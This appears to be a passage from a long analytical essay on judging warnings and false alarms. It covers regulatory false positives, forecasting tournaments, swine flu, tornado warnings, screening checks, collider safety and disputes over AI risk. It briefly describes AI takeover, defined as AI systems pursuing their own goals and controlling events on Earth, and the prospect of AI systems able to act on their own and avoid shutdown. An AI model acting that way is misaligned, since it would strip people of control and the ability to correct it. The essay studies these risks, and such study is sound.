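Researchers have seldom checked lists of false warnings closely. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of acting against a danger that did not exist. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts, then looked for reviews of the science by international panels. Where there were none, they turned to national agencies, then to journals. Hansen and Tickner later published the full list, with a verdict on each case, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

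| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded against another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
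| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation |

One of the other two genuine false alarms was about a corn disease and led the US government to have farmers plant extra corn in 1971. The other led to the swine flu program of 1976. About a third of the alleged false alarms were real risks, and slightly more than a third were unresolved.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that regulators ignored. Their evidence can't support this, partly because they define a false alarm so strictly. They count a case only if regulators took compulsory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and many British parents acted on it by refusing to have their children vaccinated. It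 doesn't count under Hansen and Tickner's definition because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine.

The result also depends on how one counts the doubtful cases. The four false alarms are about 5% of the 88 cases. If all 32 unresolved dangers and all 11 that regulators left alone were also imaginary, the figure would be 47 of 88, or 53%. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the study counted some risks as real without any demonstrated harm, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Cox argued that such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk count as "real", which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

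Sorting the cases better would not fix the sample, because it included only cases that someone had already called false alarms. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation. Checking these cases shows how often the people who called them false alarms were right. To learn how often warnings are false, one would have to start with warnings, as Mazur did, and follow each to its outcome. The dangers that regulators ignored came from a separate collection of case studies, which the European Environment Agency had chosen for that reason, so comparing the two numbers means very little.

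However, the study does give a reason to distrust lists of failed warnings. People confidently listed the warnings about the ozone layer and global warming as failures. Anyone who uses such a list to dismiss the next warning should first check how many of its entries really were false. But few of the 88 cases were warnings of anything like the end of civilization, so the error rate for lists of failed doom prophecies may be quite different.

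### Forecasts that somebody can score

Many of these problems disappear when forecasters state probabilities in advance for events with clear deadlines. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events. The experts were more worried about extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

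By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on four tests of AI.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
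| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are not independent, so multiplying their ratios together, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, greatly overstates the evidence. The results mostly reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. Even so, the people less worried about AI anticipated it less well.

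Both groups erred in the opposite direction on other subjects. For example, they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. This is another example of the accuracy paradox, and the no-change method closely resembles the rock in Alexander's parable. The median of the participants' forecasts did slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend.

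The institute had hoped to use people's accuracy on short-term forecasts to judge whose estimates of extinction to trust. But participants with the best scores on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those with the worst. So a good record on short-term questions doesn't yet give us a reason to prefer the skeptics' estimates or the worriers'. More questions will have answers in 2030.

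### Christiano's three-year warning

In a prominent warning on November 9, 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", a period that ends in November 2029. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September.

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth. By this definition, anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but such a takeover could leave most of us alive. Survivors could therefore see that he had been right, whereas a correct forecast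 of extinction would leave no one to confirm it.

When asked to be more precise, he said that the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later he said that the one-year risk of a takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and was well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third, unless the industry slowed down. He was speaking as a private citizen. One of his reasons was the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

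His forecasts can be compared with those of an imaginary skeptic who gives each event a 1% chance.

| Forecast | Christiano | If it happens, the result favors Christiano by | If it doesn't, the result favors the skeptic by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | 33% | 33 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| AI takeover within a year | 10% | 10 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| AI takeover within three years, at full speed | 50% | 50 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

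If AI development continues at full speed for three years and no takeover has happened by November 2029, we should trust Christiano's judgment about AI somewhat less. If governments slow the industry and no takeover follows, that outcome won't test his forecast of even odds, though critics will probably still count the forecast as failed.

A takeover would prove the warning right too late for anyone to act on it. The forecast of superintelligence is more useful to someone deciding whether to heed the warning, because people could check it by November 2027. Even if the forecast came true, it would confirm only half of what Christiano fears, since a skeptic could accept that superintelligence had arrived and still expect people to control it.

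## What false alarms cost

Christiano's listeners can't wait until 2029 to decide what to do, so they need some idea of what heeding him would cost if he is wrong. The examples so far have treated C as a known price, such as a night in a storm cellar or 2% of a player's wealth. Real false alarms can cost more. People pay for the precaution, the precaution may injure some of them, and afterward they may ignore a warning that is true. (A precaution can also risk a catastrophe of its own, but most do smaller kinds of harm.)

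People pay for a precaution and suffer its side effects whether the warning is true or false, but they lose trust mainly when the warning is false. Lost trust is also much harder to measure than the expense or the side effects.

### The swine flu program of 1976

In early 1976 a new strain of influenza infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists thought it was related to the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 675,000 Americans. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. Clinics opened on October 1 and had vaccinated about 45 million people by mid-December, when officials suspended the program. No epidemic came, and Hansen and Tickner count the program as one of their four genuine false alarms.

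Officials stopped the vaccinations because some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that usually passes but can kill, in the weeks after their injection. In 1979, investigators led by Lawrence Schonberger of the Centers for Disease Control estimated that the vaccine had caused slightly under one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or just over 400 in all. About 6% of the vaccinated people who developed the syndrome died, which suggests that the program caused around 25 deaths.

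Those deaths would have looked much less bad if the epidemic had come. At the same rate, vaccinating all 218 million Americans would have caused about 130 deaths. A virus that killed the same share of the population as the 1918 flu would have killed about 1.4 million people, and a vaccine that halved the toll would have saved 700,000. Counting only deaths, vaccinating everyone has a lower expected loss than vaccinating no one if the chance of such an epidemic is above about 1 in 5,500. Including the $135 million, converted to lives at the value Mueller and Stewart put on a life, raises the threshold to about 1 in 3,300. Antibiotics would probably have made a new epidemic less deadly, but even if they had prevented nine deaths in ten, the threshold would be only about 1 in 330.

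This compares vaccination only with doing nothing. Some experts had wanted to make the vaccine but store it until the virus turned up somewhere else, which would have cost most of the money but paralyzed nobody. The risk was that vaccination would then come too late, since the clinics took eleven weeks to reach a fifth of the country and an epidemic might have crossed it sooner. By December, ten months had passed without an outbreak, so an epidemic was less likely and stopping the vaccinations made sense.

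The alarm also led the new administration to remove David Sencer in February 1977. Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, had recommended the program. Alexander's queen treats her honest volcanologists in much the same way. Officials who expect such treatment have a reason to keep quiet about the next virus.

### Sixty years without the word "tornado"

In 1887, American weather officials banned the word "tornado" from Finley's forecasts because they thought the warnings did too much harm, according to Atlas Obscura's *Until 1950, U.S. Weathermen Were Forbidden From Talking About Tornados*. They feared panic, and businessmen had complained that the forecasts put investors off the region. General Adolphus Greely, Finley's new chief, told Congress that such predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes did.

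The Weather Bureau repeated its ban on the word "tornado" in its regulations of 1905, 1915 and 1934. In 1938 it let forecasters mention tornadoes to emergency workers but not to the public. Two Air Force meteorologists, Ernest Fawbush and Robert Miller, then developed their own method and correctly forecast a tornado in 1948. When the news got out, people wanted more such forecasts. In 1950 the head of the bureau allowed forecasters to use the word at their discretion.

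Greely's claim is about the loss ratio. On Finley's record, ignoring the forecasts would have done the least harm only if that ratio was below 3.6, so a warning would have had to cause more than a quarter as much harm as a tornado that struck without one. This is conceivable for districts as large as Finley's, where a warning could frighten everybody and the tornado might cross only a few farms. But nobody measured the fright, and the ban made it impossible to measure by ending the forecasts that might have caused it.

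Later evidence suggests that Greely overestimated the harm false alarms do. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto asked 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 how they felt during a tornado warning and after a false one. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.6 points higher after the false alarm and gratitude 1.4 points higher, while fear was 1.2 points lower. Anger hardly changed. These are survey answers, given long after most of the warnings, but they don't suggest that false alarms harmed the public more than tornadoes would.

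False alarms distress some people and can make a warning less useful to them. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, the evacuation siren has gone off falsely many times. The magazine Nautilus describes a resident who now leaves town every Wednesday, when the authorities test the siren. She says that if it sounded on another day, she would panic but would wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

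### How lost trust changes the calculation

Suppose a weather service is deciding whether to issue a warning that people will heed. Let C include any harm that the precaution does, and let T be the later losses from one false alarm, because fewer people heed the warnings that follow. The service expects its warning to cost C for certain and T with probability 1 − p, so warning has the lower expected loss when

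p > (C + T) / (L + T)

With a loss ratio of 100 and no loss of trust, the threshold is 1%. It rises to 5.7% if T is five times C, and to 17.5% if T is twenty times C. Lim and colleagues note, from earlier research on the US weather service, that missed storms can also damage trust. Accounting for this lowers the threshold.

The loss of trust that false alarms cause is a reason to issue warnings sparingly, but not a reason to dismiss them all. Lost trust matters only because it leads people to ignore true warnings they would otherwise have heeded. Someone who dismisses every warning already ignores the true ones, even if there has never been a false alarm.

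A small example shows what happens when people comply less. Over 1,000 days, a forecaster sees strong signs of a storm on 10 days, and 8 storms follow. On another 40 days the signs are weak, and 4 storms follow. The loss ratio is 50. If the forecaster warns only on strong signs, 20% of the warnings are false. If the forecaster also warns on weak signs, the warnings cover all 12 storms, but 76% of the warnings are false, close to the figure for American tornado warnings.

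| Share of people who heed warnings | Warn on strong signs only | Warn on weak signs too |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 210 | 50 |
| 90% | 249 | 105 |
| 80% | 288 | 160 |
| 50% | 405 | 325 |

*Total cost over 1,000 days, in multiples of C. Without any warnings it is 600.*

In every row, the town loses less if the forecaster also warns on weak signs. But people may be less likely to heed warnings that come more often. If 90% of people heed rare, reliable warnings and only half heed frequent ones, the town loses 249 with rare warnings and 325 with frequent ones. The more frequent warnings are worth issuing as long as at least 64% of people still heed them. Even if only half do, the town loses far less than it would with no warnings.

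*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) works out this trade-off in general, starting with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running up the hill, a false alarm costs them $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The villagers should therefore turn out whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten cries might then be false. In the fable they gave up after two or three false alarms, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational they were.

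In the simplest version of the model, the forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold. If the forecaster warns at 30% and above, 30% of people take shelter when warned. A low threshold produces many warnings that hardly anyone heeds, and a very high threshold produces too few warnings. When the burden of protection is small compared with the loss, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%.

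A threshold of 58% is far above C/L, which is 1% when the loss ratio is 100. At that ratio, the average cost per occasion would be about 1C if the forecaster warned at 1% and everybody listened. If only 1% listened, it would be 49.5C, barely better than the 50C of never warning. Raising the threshold to 58% lowers it to 31C, which recovers some of the loss caused by the public's impatience, but most of that loss remains.

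The gain from withholding doubtful warnings depends on how well people tolerate false alarms. With a loss ratio of 100 and users who are only mildly put off by false alarms, Roulston and Smith find that the best threshold is about 30%, which cuts the expected cost by more than half compared with warning at 1%. For rare events and very intolerant users, the gain is below 5%, because these users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur. Catastrophes are rare events, so withholding doubtful warnings may do little to make people heed the remaining ones.

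Applying the 58% threshold to extinction would also keep people from hearing about serious risks, because a forecaster who did so would not mention a 10% chance. Roulston and Smith admit that nobody knows much about how compliance varies with false alarms in practice, and they would prefer forecasters to publish probabilities and let people apply their own thresholds.

### Salted roads and rubber snakes

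LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, describe a laboratory experiment in which 354 students ran a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted brought a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. Most students got advice from a computer, which used a different threshold probability of freezing for recommending salt in each group.

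| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Recommendations | False alarms | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 1.00 |

*Influence compares the students' choices with those of students who had no advice. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference.*

Compared with students in the second row, those in the top row followed the advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn conclude that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

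Random assignment makes this design strong, because the groups differed only in the advice they got. But the advice in the top row was also worse. It included eleven extra recommendations to salt, and only two of those nights (18%) froze. Salting on such nights wasn't worth the money, so students who ignored the extra recommendations may have been using good judgment. Lowering the share of false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference, and in the bottom row the advice had no influence.

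Telling students the probability of freezing improved the average decision by about $59 a night, compared with $16 for raising the computer's threshold from 20% to 30%. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier studies in which people made better decisions, though still not the best possible ones, with numerical measures of risk than with a single best guess. But a low probability can discourage action, which is a problem for anyone who warns of catastrophes. In a related version of the salting game, students who saw a probability only slightly above the action threshold salted less often than students who saw just a temperature, probably because a one-in-five chance sounded too small to act on.

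Animals can lose trust in a particular source. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm* (Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley, 2019) reports an experiment on eight wild Australian magpies, each from a different group. Each bird heard eight recorded alarm calls from one member of its group while a rubber snake moved nearby, and eight from another member with no snake in sight. Without the snake, the share of time the birds spent on watch fell from 59% after the first call to 9% after the last. With the snake, it fell from 72% to 56%, a drop that could be due to chance.

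A magpie that sees a snake will stay alert even if it ignores the calls, so the researchers tested the birds again ten minutes later, playing one call from each of the two group members with no snake present. The birds responded more strongly to the magpie whose earlier calls had come with a snake. The sample was only eight birds, but they seem to have discounted the unreliable caller and kept listening to the other, whereas a rule of dismissing every alarm would have meant ignoring both.

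A listener may also keep responding when the response takes little effort, such as pressing a brake pedal rather than evacuating a town. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite driving simulator studies in which people braked sooner with warnings than without them, even though more than a fifth of the warnings were false.

### Tornado deaths and surveys

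The best evidence that lost trust is dangerous comes from casualty records, because laboratory experiments can't measure deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. A false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. The effect was about as large as that of warning time, so they concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

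These figures are based on actual deaths, but nobody observed whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways the statistics don't capture.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010 to ask what they had done. Where the county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

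People had little idea how often warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds put the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Their impressions also did not predict what they did. It is hard to see how a false alarm ratio they hadn't noticed could change their behavior, unless they had copied more experienced neighbors or picked up a habit of waiting.

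The 804 interviews also covered only 17 counties, so the effective sample for a question about county ratios is closer to 17 than to 804. Any other difference between those counties could have produced the result, and the calculation did not account for the strength of each storm. Only 11% of the households sampled took part. Trainor and colleagues describe their result as the first direct evidence of its kind and urge considerable caution.

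Lim and colleagues found no link between a county's actual false alarm ratio and whether people said they had taken action. The ratios in their counties averaged 87% to 88%, while respondents guessed 39% on average. About 30% of respondents lived where every tornado warning in five years had been false. Most of the ratios were so high that an effect would have been hard to detect, but this can't fully explain the result. A ratio 10 points higher went with slightly higher odds of action, and the margins of error rule out a fall as large as the 18% in the earlier interviews.

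Both results could still be right. A rise in the false alarm rate from 50% to 60% might make people less careful, while people used to a rate of 88% may not notice a rise to 98%. The timing also differed, since Trainor's interviewers asked about a storm from the past few weeks, but people in the later surveys had to remember what they did during an earlier one.

People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking action, contrary to the fable. So were people who thought the alerts were accurate. Perhaps people who pay attention to warnings notice more of both the failures and the successes. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that false alarms make people more careful.

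Students in the road-salting experiments probably had far more chances to lose patience with false alarms than most people threatened by tornadoes. They made 60 decisions in one sitting and learned each time whether the roads had frozen. The average county in the southeastern surveys had about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and the weather service doesn't tell the public afterward which ones were false. The experiments show that false alarms can reduce compliance when people see them clearly and often. False tornado warnings may also reduce compliance, but too weakly or unevenly for a survey to detect reliably.

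Explaining a false alarm also seems to matter. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises officials that one false alarm usually doesn't reduce the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened. Repeated false alarms are a bigger problem. Whoever issues the warning therefore has some control over T in the formula, and explaining a false alarm honestly afterward may be a less harmful way to reduce T than withholding the warning.

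### Whether people are tired of warnings about AI

In 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the *New York Times*, described a "crying wolf problem" for people who warn about AI. If they keep raising the alarm and nothing terrible happens, the public may stop listening. This could happen even if the advocate who looked for failed predictions about AI was right that there were none, because people's impressions of AI warnings may have little to do with the actual record, as was the case with tornado warnings.

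In surveys by the Pew Research Center, roughly half of American adults have said they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. So the public doesn't seem to have stopped listening to warnings altogether, but the survey question is broad, and people may be thinking of jobs or privacy rather than extinction.

We also can't tell from the surveys whether some fatigue has set in. Concern might have been even higher without the earlier warnings, or AI's growing capability might have raised it enough to hide a drop caused by people tiring of the warnings. And a single percentage can't show whether the people who heard the most warnings are now the least worried.

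People can also be concerned about a danger without giving anything up. The Carnation resident would still feel panic at the siren, but she would no longer leave at once. Similarly, someone can tell a pollster that AI is a serious worry and then oppose any precaution that raises prices or delays a useful product.

People also have fewer chances to learn that an AI warning was false. A tornado warning expires within the hour, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers a decade and would be hard to refute even then. Listeners may become bored long before any warning has failed, which is a different problem from the one the magpies had. To measure fatigue, researchers could remind a random half of a sample about earlier AI warnings, then ask everyone how much they would pay for a particular precaution.

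## Whether real warnings can be told from false ones

People would tire of false alarms more slowly if someone filtered most of them out first. A listener could make a small effort to check each warning and heed only those that pass. Whether this works better than dismissing or heeding every warning depends on how accurate the check is and how much effort it takes.

### A check at a hundredth of the price

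Suppose 10,000 warnings arrive, and 10 of them are real. Heeding a warning costs C, and dismissing a real one costs L. A quick check costs C/100 and passes 90% of real warnings and 10% of false ones. Screening all the warnings then costs:

- 100C for the checks;
- 1,008C for heeding the 9 real and 999 false warnings that pass;
- L for the one real warning that the check rejects.

The total for screening is 1,108C + L, compared with 10L for dismissing everything and 10,000C for heeding everything. Screening has a lower total than dismissing everything when 9L is more than 1,108C, which means a loss ratio above about 123, and a lower total than heeding everything when the ratio is below 8,892. At a ratio of 1,000, the total is 2,108C for screening and 10,000C for either alternative.

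The check saves this much even though more than 99% of the warnings that pass it are false. Passing raises the probability that a warning is true from 0.1% to 0.9%, and failing lowers it to about 0.01%. For most loss ratios between 123 and 8,892, the action threshold lies between the probabilities after failing and passing, so the result changes what the listener should do.

| Real warnings passed | False warnings passed | Cost of one check | Loss ratios at which screening is cheapest |
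|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.01C | 123 to 8,892 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.01C | 263 to 3,947 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.01C | 443 to 2,299 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01C | 684 to 1,475 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.01C | None |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5C | 668 to 3,992 |

The range shrinks as the check becomes less sensitive or more expensive, and it disappears when the check does no better than chance. Even the best check in the table is not worth using if it costs more than about 80% as much as heeding the warning.

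Under a stricter criterion, a check with the same sensitivity as the one in the first row could pass half the real warnings and only 0.5% of the false ones. Screening would then have the lowest expected loss at loss ratios from about 31 to 1,969.

### What a checker could look for

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, two former White House security officials, proposed a way to check warnings in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They studied experts who had foreseen disasters, such as the flooding of New Orleans and the collapse of Bernard Madoff's fraud, but could not get officials to act, and they listed features that such cases tend to share. The warning comes from a proven expert who argues from data. Often nothing like the predicted disaster has happened before, or nobody in particular is responsible for preventing it. Critics may have a professional stake in the old view, or say that now is not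 the time to deal with the problem.

Expertise and data are reasons to believe a warning. The other features mostly explain why people ignored it, and they also apply to cranks. Clarke and Eddy's cases also came from warnings that proved right, so they can show how often real warnings have a feature but not how often false ones do. If, for example, 90% of vindicated experts and 60% of mistaken experts argued from data, finding data behind an expert's warning would multiply the odds that it is right by only 1.5.

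A check can also look much better in tests than in use. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hindsight can similarly mislead people who study ignored experts, since they may think an expert's data were good partly because the disaster happened.

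A warning can sometimes be checked without statistics. In January 1986 the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that cold weather could make rubber seals fail on the space shuttle Challenger. NASA launched it anyway, and all seven people on board died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this warning with those about AI. The engineers had no large trials either, and the probabilities used in risk management often come from experts who disagree. Both facts count against an objection the paper considers, that the engineers had objective probabilities to rely on. The engineers did have a specific mechanism and damaged seals from earlier flights, and others could examine both. Postponing the launch would also have done little harm compared with losing the shuttle and its crew.

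### The safety of particle colliders

Physicists have done checks of this kind on their own colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collider might make a black hole, or "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Reviewing these fears took some physicists' time, but heeding them would have meant giving up machines that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

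The reviewers relied largely on evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the universe, many at much higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, an influential analysis put the chance of making dangerous strange matter below 2 in a billion per year.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a figure like this gives only the probability of disaster if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

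P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report gives the risk of a disaster as one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. This is nearly all of the total risk, which is about a thousand times the reported figure.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The strange matter analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the risk it calculated.

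The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. It ignored the anthropic shadow, since a destroyed planet leaves no observers. They corrected for this and got a risk below one in a trillion per year. (Anyone who sides with Thomas about the shadow may think there was less to correct.)

For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, a later review used three arguments about black holes, each meant to hold if the previous one failed:

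- Several theories imply that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once.
- If they did not evaporate, they would be dangerous only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which known physics suggests they could not.
- If they could, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or cosmic rays would already have made enough of them to destroy stars that astronomers can still see.

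If each of the three arguments had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be one in a million. It would be higher if the arguments shared assumptions. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the review's physicists, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Three arguments cannot justify a figure that small, because the chance that they share a mistake is far larger.

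Ord and colleagues asked how safe the collider would have to be if society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety case, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown that it was that low.

But a mistake in a safety proof is not itself a sign of danger. If the chance of disaster when the proof is flawed is one in a million, the expected number of deaths is below one. The formula shows that the calculated risk is too low, but it doesn't show how high the real risk is, because that depends on how dangerous the experiment seemed before anyone wrote a safety report.

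The formula is most useful against extreme confidence. Suppose a skeptic has an argument that the chance of an AI takeover is one in a billion. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the chance of a takeover would then be 5%, the total chance is about 1 in 2,000. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%, such as Morgenthau's. It barely changes an estimate of 10%, so we can't use it to judge whether Hubinger's figure is right.

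### Experts who debated and still disagreed

Long discussions have done little to settle which warnings about AI are sound. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In April and May 2023, the organizers tried again with 22 people, half worried about AI and half skeptical. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

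| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems able to act on their own and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

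Scholars in other fields report somewhat more change in beliefs after working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

The two groups disagreed less about longer periods. For a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group thought more about what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Much of their dispute was therefore about the speed of change, which people can observe.

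Experts and superforecasters have since moved closer together on how fast AI will advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a different panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than other groups had. Seeing that progress may have changed the superforecasters' minds more than months of argument did.

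Agreeing on how fast AI will progress would narrow the question of how great the risk is, though it would not settle it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from mid-2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

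People can also agree on a precaution without agreeing on the probability. Under Mueller and Stewart's formula, if a catastrophe would kill every American and a program would halve the risk, the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% would justify spending about $17 billion a year, and the worried group's 20% would justify nearly $3 trillion. A $10 billion program that halved the risk would be justified under either estimate. One skeptic in the 2023 project thought the same policy was right whether the chance of most people dying was 1% or 25%.

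AI systems may make a second opinion much cheaper. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, but AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) asked four leading models how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2050. Their median estimate was 6%, with a range from 1.5% to 7.5%, compared with 2% from human experts.

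Nobody yet knows how well skill on ordinary questions carries over to unusual ones like this. The models also learned from much of the same text, so their four estimates are not independent. Some of the companies that issue the warnings built the models.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Even after a check, the probability may be too uncertain to tell whether it is above or below the action threshold. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends reporting that uncertainty with two numbers instead of one. For example, if a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. One should prepare for a star if the action threshold is 10%, but not if it is 80%. If the threshold is 40%, which falls within the range, it makes sense to look at the hidden sides.

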